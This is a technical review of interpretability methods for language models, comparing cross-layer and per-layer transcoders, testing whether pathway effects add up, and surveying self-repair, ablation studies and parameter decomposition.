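If CLTs take shortcuts in language models, early layers should have a disproportionate share of the active features. Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with an average of about 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, the number was similar across layers, even though the researchers had trained all the layers jointly, as in a CLT.

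They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on a few dozen prompts, including memorized texts, prompts they had written and ordinary sentences from the internet. For each graph, they added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, starting from the lowest layer. With per-layer transcoders, the total rose fairly evenly with depth. With the CLT, almost all of it came from layers 0 and 1.

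These results fit the theory, but legitimate merging would also move features to earlier layers. Replacing seven Copenhagen features with one at layer 1 has that effect even if the later features add nothing new. The Gemma comparison used public transcoders from different teams, so other differences in training may also have contributed.

The extreme concentration in layer 0 isn't universal either. In the CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, the number of active features peaked at layer 16 with both Zhuo and colleagues' own method and JumpReLU. Early layers still had more active features than their low reconstruction error seemed to require, such as 13.8 at layer 3. The last layers needed few of their own, partly because features from earlier layers were already reconstructing their outputs. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both patterns to the small penalty for extra writing vectors. So this incentive seems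 to operate in a larger model without pushing most of the active features into the lowest layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for unfaithfulness in the features of two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They measured how much of each feature's writing goes to later layers and how closely its reading vector matches that of a real neuron. The two measures were negatively correlated in every layer they report, from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the original computation. However, a faithful CLT could also produce this correlation, because we wouldn't expect a feature that the model really does spread over several layers to match one neuron in one layer.

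### Two explanations of the MIT license

The choice of transcoder can also change a researcher's conclusion. Gemma 2 2B has memorized the MIT software license and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both kinds of transcoder.

In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features together raise the probability of "sell" to nearly 100%. One group promotes forms of the word, such as "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs, including "build", "fill" and "bake". A reader of this graph would conclude that the model is using its ordinary grammar, with a few memorized associations correcting the result.

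The CLT graph also has features that promote "sell", but they connect mostly to features at layers 0 and 1, which identify individual tokens or are active almost all the time. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb-list features. A reader of this graph would conclude that the model has memorized the text.

To check that the verb-list features were real, the researchers generated 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without such lists. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Suppressing the features changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". In an invented license with a similar list, suppressing them shifted the prediction toward words such as "publishing" and "licensing".

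This is fairly strong evidence that the features do something general that the CLT graph leaves out. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally recalls the MIT license, because the model may respond when someone changes a direction even if it never needed a separate step to compute that direction. Lange and colleagues accept that the model might be using a lookup table here, in which case the CLT would be right and the intermediate structure would be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. This is also a single case, and the abstract of the paper's ICML 2026 version still describes the evidence from language models as preliminary.

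### Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too

Per-layer transcoders can't skip a layer, but they can take shortcuts within one. Olah demonstrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs finds almost exactly these features. Olah then made up 5% of the training data with a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed a new feature that recognized p and wrote p as its output, although the original layer doesn't treat that input specially. Sparsity again explains this, because one feature can do what would otherwise take three.

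The mistake doesn't affect the transcoder's output at p, but it does affect how that output responds to small changes in the input. Suppose the new feature's strength is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). At p this is 1, so the feature correctly writes 1 to each of the first three outputs. If x₁ rises to 1.1, the transcoder raises all three outputs to 1.1, whereas the real layer raises only the first.

A layer's Jacobian is the table of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. Comparing a transcoder's Jacobian with the original layer's can therefore detect this kind of error. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for a per-layer transcoder on Gemma 3 4B and found an alignment of only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Almost all of that alignment came from features that closely match individual neurons. The other features alone reached about 0.05.

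Researchers shouldn't expect a perfect score. Olah argues that if a feature uses ten neurons that also help represent other things, the Jacobian will contain about nine small components unrelated to the feature. Still, a score of 0.3 is low enough that a per-layer graph can't serve as the ground truth for judging a CLT.

### Whether unusual inputs are the real test

One critic of Lange and colleagues' work argued that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unusual inputs, and suggested trying the XOR network on values other than 1 and −1. The simplified lookup table fails such a test. For the input (3, 0, 0, 0), the real network computes e = 2 and i = 1, but all four lookup features are off, so the table gives 0.

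Lange replied that this test is useful but not enough to establish faithfulness. Two systems could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. A description of how the first system works would be wrong for the second, even though their outputs always match.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict outputs on familiar text may not care which method the model uses. But people often trace circuits to find out whether a model works through intermediate steps or has memorized the answer, and a CLT that replaces the steps with a lookup table gives the wrong result. It would also mislead anyone trying to edit the model. Disabling e, f, g and h breaks the real XOR network, but the CLT predicts no change in the answer.

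### Proposed fixes

Lange and colleagues think the most promising near-term remedy is to penalize the sum of the norms at each layer instead of the joint length, so that merging features would no longer reduce the penalty. They had not tested this, but Hansen reports an informal trial from training CLTs for Qwen 3 models. The distribution of active features over layers barely changed, and the norms of the writing vectors became more varied, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the penalty's tanh function.

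The tanh may be part of the reason for the small effect, because it limits the penalty on any one feature. Suppose that constant times the feature's strength is 1. A feature that writes to one layer with a norm of 1 then has a penalty of tanh(1), or 0.76. If it writes to 16 layers with a norm of 1 in each, the penalty is tanh(4) with the joint length and tanh(16) with summed norms, and both are almost exactly 1. Two separate one-layer features would have a total penalty of 1.52. Merging them into one feature therefore still lowers the penalty under either rule, at least for strongly active features.

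Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would rule out the longest shortcuts and make training take much less compute. For an 80-layer model, a window of five layers needs about 400 decoder matrices, compared with 3,240 if features can write to every later layer. But a CLT could still skip steps inside the window, and it would need several features for a concept that persists through the whole model.

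Lange and colleagues also suggest penalizing large differences in the number of active features between layers. However, a layer that does very little could then acquire features with no real function. A more direct approach would reward features whose activity follows that of the model's neurons.

Olah proposes adding the mismatch between the two Jacobians to the training loss. Calculating them in full would take a great deal of compute, but the difference can be estimated with little compute by checking how both respond to small random changes. In the absolute-value example, this removed the feature that had memorized p, although some of the other features were still slightly off. Olah presents the result as very preliminary and warns that a transcoder might learn to reduce the added loss in unintended ways, for example with features that have large weights but are barely active, which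 alter the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty.

Jacobian matching, applied to a CLT one layer at a time, would catch the XOR shortcut. The real layer 1 responds to changes in e, f, g and h, while the CLT's prediction for that layer doesn't depend on them. But Jacobian matching would also penalize a CLT for predicting a later layer's output from an early Copenhagen feature, even if the later layers only amplify that feature. CLT features can write to later layers without reading from them, which makes the graph short but also makes the shortcut possible. Lange and colleagues suspect that faithfulness and efficient merging are fundamentally in tension in the present architecture.

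## Whether the contributions of different pathways add up

If the effects of different pathways always added up, researchers could study each pathway alone and predict the effect of any combination. This matters for Sharkey's suggestion to look for directions in code space. Each direction would describe a pathway, roughly a set of gates that tend to switch together. Sharkey conjectured that if no neuron took part in two such directions, one could understand the network by adding the directions up, but strongly expected them to interact.

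### When two pathways add

Whether Sharkey's condition is enough depends on what "taking part" means. Suppose one pathway runs through neuron u and another through neuron v, and both feed a later neuron w:

w = ReLU(u + v − 1.5)

y = u + v + 4w

Each pathway raises its own neuron from 0 to 1. The code for (u, v, w) is 100 with the first pathway alone and 010 with the second alone, so no neuron is on in both. Adding the two codes would give 110, but with both pathways w's total is 0.5 and the actual code is 111. The output y is 1 with either pathway alone and 4 with both, so the interaction term (the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects) is 2.

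w could be counted as part of both pathways, because it receives a signal from each. The condition would then be enough, but a transformer would almost never meet it, since every MLP neuron reads the whole residual stream. It would also rule out some cases where the contributions do add. If the bias of w were 1 instead of −1.5, w would always be on, with a value of 1 when neither pathway was active, 2 when one was and 3 when both were. Each active pathway would add exactly 1, even though both use the neuron.

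A better sufficient condition for the effects of two pathways to add in a ReLU network is that every neuron receiving signals from both keeps the same gate, on or off, in all four cases: neither pathway active, each one alone, and both. Such a neuron outputs either zero or the sum of what it receives, so the signals don't interact there. Neurons that only one pathway reaches can switch on or off without affecting additivity. Additivity therefore depends on the pair of pathways and the particular input, and the wiring alone doesn't determine it. The condition isn't necessary, because interactions at different neurons can cancel.

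### Sources of interaction in a transformer

ReLU gates are only one of the places where signals in a transformer can combine other than by addition. The numbers in these examples are invented:

| Source | Example | Separate changes in output | Joint change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gate flips | A neuron computes ReLU(u + v − 1.5), and the pathways raise u and v from 0 to 1 | 0 and 0 | +0.5 |
| Pathways share a neuron | The neuron outputs a + b = 1 + 2, and removing either pathway removes the neuron | −3 and −3 | −3 |
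| An attention pattern changes | One pathway raises a head's attention to a word from 0.2 to 0.6, and the other raises the value it copies from 1 to 2 | +0.4 and +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Normalization rescales the stream | One slot of the stream holds 3, each pathway writes 4 to an empty slot of its own, and normalization divides everything by the stream's length | −0.4 and −0.4 in the first slot | −0.53 |
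| A later layer compensates | One head adds 2 to a score, and a backup head adds 2 only if the first is missing; the experiment removes them | 0 and 0 | −2 |

Normalization is the hardest of these problems to avoid. Even pathways that share no neurons or heads change the length of the same residual stream vector, although the effect is small if each writes only a small part of it. The shared-neuron problem arises partly because the experimenter removes a whole neuron twice, once with each pathway. It goes away if they cut individual connections instead and no gate flips.

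### Why attribution graphs add up on one prompt

In an attribution graph, a feature's preactivation is exactly the sum of its incoming edges, because the graph holds attention patterns and normalization factors fixed. The edges divide up a number the model has already computed, so they would add up to it however strongly the sources interacted.

For example, take a feature with a threshold of 3 and two incoming edges of 2. Its preactivation is 4, so the feature is active at strength 4, and each edge accounts for half. Removing one source lowers the preactivation to 2, below the threshold, so the feature switches off. Removing either source therefore lowers the activation by 4, twice the edge's value, and removing both also lowers it by 4. The thresholds are part of the local replacement model, so even that model isn't additive under intervention. In the original model, attention and normalization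 also change, and the discrepancies compound over later layers.

The pathways Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition are a good test of what "adding up" should mean. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one pathway that determines the last digit, 5, and others that estimate the size of the answer. A person can understand each pathway separately, but neither kind gives the answer alone, so it isn't obvious that their contributions are additive.

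In the simplest case, each kind of pathway just adds to the scores of the answers it favors. For example, two numbers below 100 have 199 possible sums. Suppose the last-digit pathway adds 6 to the score of every sum ending in 5, and the size pathway adds 6 to the score of every sum from 90 to 99. After the softmax, the probability of 95 is 0.5% with neither pathway, 4.9% with only the last-digit pathway, 9.6% with only the size pathway and 93% with both. The pathways therefore interact strongly in their effect on the probability, even though their contributions to the score simply add. If they instead fed into a feature for 95 that activated only when both were present, they would interact in the scores as well. Distinguishing these cases would require running the model with both pathways, with each one missing and with both missing.

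### Removing layers from residual networks

The idea that paths contribute more or less independently predates most work on language models. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers in which each block adds its output to its input. A signal can pass through each block or skip it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. Deleting one block removes half of these paths, whereas deleting a layer from a network without skip connections breaks every path.

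Veit and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer residual network of 54 blocks, which they had not trained to tolerate missing parts. Deleting any one block made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where deletion did modest damage. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. When they deleted more blocks from the residual network at random, or shuffled their order, the error rose smoothly. Deleting 10 blocks leaves only one path in 1,024, yet the error was still around 0.2.

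Veit and colleagues conclude that the paths don't depend strongly on each other and behave like an ensemble, a group of models that vote. The result is striking, but it is weak evidence for additivity. They measured accuracy, which can stay the same while the underlying scores change a lot. The 2ⁿ paths are also not separate terms in a sum. With two blocks, the output is

y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

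and f₂ is nonlinear, so one can't split its output into a part due to x and a part due to f₁(x) without fixing the gates. A network can survive the loss of a part because the part did little, or because something else made up for it. Only in the first case does the small effect tell us what the part was doing.

### Self-repair

Language models often make up for missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers while a model recalled facts, and found that another layer would compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to develop. Most removals affected only a small number of later layers.

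Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that self-repair occurs beyond a few hand-picked tasks. They removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes, using text from the whole training distribution. Later parts of the model usually restored only some of the lost effect, and the amount varied widely between prompts. Sometimes they overcorrected, leaving the effect larger than before.

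Two of the mechanisms they identified match sources of interaction described above. One is the final normalization, which scales up everything else in the stream if removing a head reduces the stream's norm. The other involves a few neurons, which they call anti-erasure neurons, that counteract an earlier head's output and do so less when that head is removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that models do not detect damage and respond to it, although the word "repair" suggests that they do. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the score difference between the right and wrong verdicts. They moved these core neurons in steps from their normal values toward the values they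 take on the opposite statement, and measured at each step how much later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict.

If later parts reacted to damage, their contributions should stay level for a while and then rise. Instead, most followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the core signal, from 1 (normal) to −1 (fully reversed), "own" is a constant for each direction and type of statement, and γ is the slope. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which means they oppose the core more strongly as the core gets stronger. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at two others reasonably well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). So the opposition is already present in the intact model and disappears when the core is removed. The proportion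 of opposing directions is weak evidence about models in general, because the researchers chose directions that write words related to truth and falsity.

Even with a straight line, the effects of removals may not add. If a later neuron takes input from the core, the two share a path, and summing the effects of removing each separately counts that path twice, as with neurons a and c in the small network.

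Ahmad and colleagues found that changes in the final normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This is less than one might expect from Rushing and Nanda's work, but the two groups removed different kinds of parts, and Ahmad and colleagues studied a single task with a one-word answer.

### Measuring interactions in a known circuit

The circuit that lets GPT-2 small complete the sentence about Mary and John is a natural place to measure interactions, because Wang and colleagues tested groups of heads as well as single ones. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, returned to it with 1,000 pairs of prompts. They "removed" heads by giving them their activations from a comparison prompt with three unrelated names, and recorded how far the score of the correct name fell relative to the wrong one:

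| Heads removed | Fall in the score difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Removing everything does less damage than removing the circuit alone. The separate effects add up to 6.19, so the interaction term is about −2.5. With the circuit in place, the other heads help the model choose the right name. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model toward the wrong one, so removing them too reduces the damage. This happened on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so it wasn't an artifact of averaging.

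The effects of some single heads depend just as much on the rest of the network. One of the main heads that copy the name has an effect of 0.29 if researchers remove it from a run on the original prompt, and 2.58 if they restore it in a run on the comparison prompt. Both numbers are correct. They differ because the rest of the network is in a different state in each run, just as the two interaction values in the small network depended on whether neurons a and b started out present or absent.

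The backup heads responded differently when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the three main name-copying heads. The effect of one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But of the four backups that behave most like the main heads, three hardly changed, so their effects and those of the main group nearly add. A head's behavior in the intact model therefore doesn't clearly show whether its effect will add to that of the main heads.

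Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove when such interactions must be small. The interaction between a component and the signals that bypass it is zero if everything downstream is affine over the states tested. Otherwise, its size is limited by how far the component and the bypassing signals move and by how curved the downstream function is. The choice of comparison prompt therefore matters. The researchers ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by their effects when removed and again by their effects when restored. The rankings agreed almost perfectly (0.996) when the comparison prompt only changed a word from singular to plural. With unrelated names, the agreement fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

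Hand-built networks can make the problem look smaller than it is. Of 129 small transformers compiled from computer programs, 99 had practically no interactions of this kind. Unlike in trained models, each variable in these transformers has its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs.

Even in GPT-2 small, though, the effects of some connections come close to adding up. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examines the link from the heads that suppress the repeated name "John" to a head that copies "Mary". When the researchers kept the copying head's output constant, the effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its usual magnitude. A repeat on 24 new prompts met the preset criteria in all eight sentence templates. Together with the results for whole circuits, this suggests that additivity has to be tested for each connection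 and each kind of intervention.

### AND, OR and adding relations

A rougher approach is to sort connections into types. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three relations between a component and its inputs. In an AND relation, the component works only if it gets all its inputs. In an OR relation, any one of them is enough. In an adding relation, called an ADDER gate, each input makes its own contribution.

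Which relations an experiment can detect depends on whether it removes or restores an input. Removing one input from a normal run has an effect under AND, but not under OR, because another input can still produce the result. Restoring one input in a run on a comparison prompt has an effect under OR, but not under AND, because the other inputs are still missing. When inputs add, both removal and restoration have an effect. Chen and colleagues therefore search for circuits in both directions. They label connections found by both searches as adding, those found only by removal as AND, and those found only by restoration as OR.

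The AND, OR and adding labels were checked in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND relations, removing two connections changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR relations, removing one did very little. For adding relations, removing two had a clearly larger effect than removing one. The inputs to OR relations almost always came from heads with the same function, which makes sense if these relations are mostly backups. AND relations typically joined heads with different functions.

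Additive relations contributed considerably more to the output than AND or OR relations, which is encouraging for studying paths one at a time. But the test doesn't establish exact addition, since two removals together can do more damage than either alone without that damage equalling the sum of the two. Chen and colleagues also measured damage by how much the output probabilities changed, and contributions that add in the scores don't necessarily add in the probabilities.

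We also can't tell from their data what share of a model's connections add. A greedy search found nearly equal numbers of all three types, whereas a method that learns which connections to keep found far more adding ones. If one of the two searches keeps more connections than the other, some adding connections also get the wrong label.

### Combining learned features

Interactions between learned features matter more directly for attribution graphs. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured them on a continuous scale in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 strongest SAE features at one layer and one token, removed them in hundreds of random combinations, and recorded a score such as the language model's preference for the correct verb. They then fitted an additive model, in which each feature has one fixed effect and the effects are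 summed. They measured interaction as the share of the variation in the score that this additive model failed to predict on new combinations, which would be 0 if the effects added perfectly.

Across three models and six tasks, the typical share of variation that single-feature effects didn't account for was between 0.015 and 0.082, so they typically accounted for more than 90% in every setting. The later layers alone don't explain this, because the share was higher in all 18 settings when the researchers described the same part of the activation vector with randomly rotated directions. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12. The effects of SAE features therefore seem to add up better than those of arbitrary directions.

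These measurements come from fairly late layers, where little computation remains. Earlier layers usually gave higher shares. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the share was 0.30 at layer 4 and 0.01 at layer 10. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception on the same task, with 0.20 at layer 8 and 0.26 at layer 27. When the researchers removed only half of each feature, the share fell in eight of nine settings.

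The additive model did much worse in the test most relevant to multi-layer units. Ma and colleagues took 16 published feature directions in Llama 3.1 8B, each from a different layer between 12 and 30, that other researchers had selected for improving answers to difficult multiple-choice questions. They added these directions to the model in 1,024 combinations and measured its accuracy on 1,400 questions. The additive model failed to explain 64% of the variation in accuracy. Adding a term for every pair of features reduced this to 39%, so combinations of three or more features probably matter too, though some of the remainder may be fitting error.

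Spreading the features over layers may explain some of the difference, because the intervention at layer 12 changes what the model computes before the intervention at layer 14. Features at a single layer can't affect each other in this way. But the whole difference shouldn't be attributed to this, because this experiment added directions that might not have been present, whereas the earlier one removed features that were. Accuracy also changes less smoothly than a score, since it changes only when the top answer does.

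Related work puts the interactions into the dictionary itself. *PolySAE* (2026) describes a decoder with terms that multiply feature strengths together. One of these products combines a "coffee" feature with a "star" feature and picks out text about Starbucks, a meaning that neither feature has alone. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) predicted what an SAE had missed at one layer of a 3-billion-parameter model. The additional terms reduced the error by 23%, but only 4.5% of that improvement came from products, and the rest came from ordinary linear terms. Claflin also reports that one learned combination changed the scores of formal and emotional words in a non-additive way, but the evidence is modest because it comes from a single feature, with a p-value of 0.027.

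### Components that add up to the weights

All the units so far describe what happens to activations. One can instead divide up the network's weights, which are the same for every input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It treats all the weights as one long list θ and looks for components of the same length that add up to it:

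θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

Since a component has an entry for every weight in the network, it can cover part of a neuron, several attention heads or several layers. The hope is that each component is one mechanism, such as the part of the weights that stores the fact that the sky is blue. Training minimizes three losses:

1. Faithfulness: the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
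2. Minimality: the difference between the network's output and the output of a network that uses only the few components most important for the input. Gradients provide the estimate of importance.
3. Simplicity: a penalty on active components whose weight matrices are complicated or spread over many layers.

Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, whose strengths are its singular values. The simplicity loss raises each singular value to a power p below 1 and adds up the results. With p = ½, two rank-one matrices of strength 1 give a loss of 2, while a single one of strength 2 gives about 1.41. The loss therefore favors components made of few rank-one matrices, but a component can still span several layers when the computation does.

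Braun and colleagues tested this on a network that they knew spread the computation of each function across two layers. It has 100 inputs and two MLP layers of 25 neurons each, and it approximates x + ReLU(x) for each input. Because there are 100 functions and only 50 neurons, each function has to share neurons with others. APD found components that mostly corresponded to one input's function each and used the right neurons in both layers, whereas a dictionary trained on one layer can't provide units that span both.

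The components didn't match the functions perfectly, since some components covered two functions and some functions needed several components. Both problems also occurred in a version with a single MLP layer, though the two-layer version had more imperfections. In the single-layer version, Braun and colleagues also removed half of the components at random. The output usually changed only slightly if they kept the components for the active inputs, but otherwise the error rose sharply.

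Components whose weights add up to the network's weights need not have effects that add up, even in a network without gates. Suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, so that y = w₂w₁x, and both weights are 2. Two identical components with weights (1, 1) add up to (2, 2). At x = 1, each component alone gives an output of 1, but the full network gives 4. The missing 2 comes from signals that pass through the first layer of one component and the second layer of the other. Components confined to one layer each can have the same problem. Weights of (2, 0) and (0, 2) also add up to (2, 2), but each component alone gives 0 and the two together give 4. In a purely linear network, the effects add if no component uses in a later layer what another produced in an earlier one.

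Gates can also prevent contributions from adding up within a single layer. Suppose one component gives a ReLU neuron a weight of 2 and another gives it a weight of −1. At x = 1, the neuron outputs 1 with both components, 2 with the first alone and 0 with the second alone. The separate outputs sum to 2 instead of 1, even though the weights sum correctly to 1.

The faithfulness loss accounts for every weight, so none is left over to do unexplained computation. It doesn't by itself prevent a component from producing the right output through the wrong steps, so Braun and colleagues sometimes also trained the reduced network to match some of the original network's hidden activations.

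APD's successors still require the components to sum to the weights, and still favor few, simple components per input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) stops using gradients to estimate which components matter. It tests this directly by randomly weakening the supposedly unnecessary components and checking that the output barely changes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces VPD, which searches for the combination of removals that damages the output most, and trains the components so that even this combination has little effect. The paper applies VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

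VPD searches for the worst combination of removals because some components can back each other up. If two components can replace each other, removing either one alone does nothing, and a method that tests components one at a time would classify both as unnecessary. Removing both breaks the output, so VPD has to classify at least one as necessary. It requires that removing any combination of the components it classifies as unnecessary on an input has almost no effect, which leaves little room for interactions among them. The necessary components can still interact with each other.

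The newer methods also lack APD's ability to represent a mechanism that spans several layers with a single component. An APD component is as long as the whole list of weights, so it takes as much memory as the model itself. To save memory, the newer methods use rank-one pieces that each belong to a single weight matrix. In attention layers these pieces often span several heads, but reassembling a mechanism that spans layers takes an additional step that groups pieces together. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to do this but rarely used it, because most of the pieces were interpretable on their own.

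## How multi-layer descriptions compare with per-layer features

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are simpler to train than cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and crosscoders, so anyone choosing between them has to decide whether features that span several layers are worth the added complexity. Ameisen and colleagues made the most detailed comparison by training a CLT and a set of PLTs on the same 18-layer model, with 10 million features each.

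### Length of the explanation

An attribution graph is easier to follow when fewer steps separate the prompt from the answer. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with the average path length, weighting each path by its influence. In the earlier graph with three nodes, the word had an influence of 0.25 on the next token directly and 0.75 through the feature, so the average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.75 steps.

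For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path length is 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. The CLT's path is shorter partly because it collapses the chain of Copenhagen features. The difference of 1.4 steps matters because the reader has to interpret a new set of features at every step.

Crosscoders similarly shorten the description of a model's activations. Lindsey and colleagues found that crosscoders needed far fewer active features than separate SAEs to reconstruct the activations of all the layers in an 18-layer model. A researcher could in theory train the SAEs first and then group the features that fire together, but this is difficult in practice, partly because of randomness in SAE training.

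### How much of the answer a graph accounts for

The 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". These are the scores of the two graphs for that prompt:

| Dictionary | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness score gives partial credit, while the replacement score counts only influence that starts from the words of the prompt. So the per-layer transcoders do almost as well as the cross-layer transcoder at a typical step but lose far more influence over the whole route.

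Path length alone could explain most of the CLT's advantage. If 80% of the influence survives each step and the average CLT path has 2.3 steps, about 0.8^2.3 = 0.60 of it is left at the end. For per-layer features, with 78% surviving each step and 3.7 steps, about 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 is left. Both results are close to the real replacement scores, although the calculation is rough and uses path lengths from the Copenhagen prompt. It suggests that the CLT does better mainly because its paths have fewer steps at which influence is lost, and much less because its features are better.

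A high replacement score is limited evidence that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is faithful to the model, because a CLT that skips one of the model's real steps also has fewer points where reconstruction error can interrupt the path from input to output. In the perturbation tests, neither the CLT nor the per-layer design was clearly more faithful.

The ranking from the single prompt also held on average over 260 prompts. Moving from PLTs to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change in method, and adding more features helped less and less. The CLT's replacement model also predicted the same next token as the original model more often than the PLTs' did.

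Making a replacement model's outputs more accurate doesn't necessarily improve its graphs. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 further to match the model's predicted probabilities. The mismatch (KL divergence) fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### Training cost

A CLT takes more computation to train than a set of PLTs because it has more writing vectors. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, since its first layer has none. A set of PLTs therefore needs 17 encoder matrices and 17 decoder matrices, while a CLT needs 17 encoder matrices and 17 + 16 + … + 1 = 153 decoder matrices. With the same number of features, the CLT has five times as many parameters (170 matrices against 34) and needs about five times as much computation per training token.

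A fair comparison gives both designs the same resources. Ameisen and colleagues report that with equal training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others. CLTs need far fewer features to reach a given level of performance, which makes up for the extra compute each feature requires. *The Circuits Research Landscape* also reports that on GPT-2, CLTs generally outperformed PLTs with the same number of parameters. But it describes the PLTs as "not dramatically worse", so a group with limited computing power can use them without losing much performance.

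Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 2 million features on a billion tokens for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one H100 processor. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so by the same arithmetic, per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with as many features would take about 30 hours. For Gemma 2 9B, a CLT with 5 million features and three times as much data would take about 3,844 hours.

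These estimates assume that the computer processes every feature for every token, although very few are active. Skipping the inactive features helps CLTs most, because nearly all their extra parameters are in the decoders. In principle, this could reduce a CLT's computation by a factor of up to half the number of layers. Zhuo and colleagues achieved a 2.9-fold speedup, which is a more realistic guide for now.

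Memory can be a bigger obstacle than computation. Researchers can train PLTs one layer at a time, but they have to train all the layers of a CLT together. Storing a billion tokens' activations from every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model takes over 130 terabytes. Researchers usually store activations so they can shuffle tokens from different texts. Ameisen and colleagues got significantly worse results without shuffling, while *The Circuits Research Landscape* reports that skipping it made training less stable but had little effect on the final result.

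Several teams have looked for a design that needs less compute but keeps the benefits of a CLT. One candidate, the skip transcoder, is a PLT with an additional linear map from the MLP's input to its output. These maps can carry an earlier feature's signal into later MLP outputs, almost as if the feature had extra writing vectors. On GPT-2, adding the maps lowered the reconstruction error but did not improve the replacement score, perhaps because the maps also pass on errors from earlier layers.

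An incremental cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gives each feature one encoder and one decoder per layer. A feature's strength at a layer is the sum of the contributions from its encoders at that layer and all earlier layers, so features that start at different layers can share writing vectors. It can run with as little computation as per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with the same total number of features. On its own it did no better than PLTs with the same number of parameters, but with skip connections it did about as well as an ordinary CLT of the same size. This looks like the most promising compromise, though the researchers were still investigating why it worked.

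A crosscoder with 10,000 features for an 18-layer model takes as much computation to train as 18 SAEs with 10,000 features each (180,000 features in total). Lindsey and colleagues found that crosscoders had a much lower loss than SAEs with the same total number of features, but at large budgets they needed about twice the computation to reach the same loss. Weakly causal crosscoders, whose features read from a single layer, fell between SAEs and ordinary crosscoders.

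This loss does not account for the benefit of merging features across layers, so it matters most to someone studying a single layer, for whom an SAE is the better choice. A crosscoder is more useful for getting a short list of the features active anywhere in the model, and versions with shared weights, such as fmxcoders, may improve this tradeoff.

### Steering with a feature that writes to many layers

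Steering means strengthening or weakening a feature to change what the model does. With a per-layer feature, a researcher adds its writing vector in one place and lets the rest of the model respond. A CLT feature has several writing vectors, and adding all of them could count the same effect twice.

Fixing the altered MLP outputs over a range of layers avoids this, but no single experiment captures the feature's whole effect. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, a change that the feature causes at layer 3 can't affect the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5, because those are already fixed. Extending the range to the last layer would fix every MLP output in the model and leave no response to observe.

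The alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range after each change. This includes the knock-on effects, but it requires repeatedly converting activations to features and back, and the errors from these conversions can cascade.

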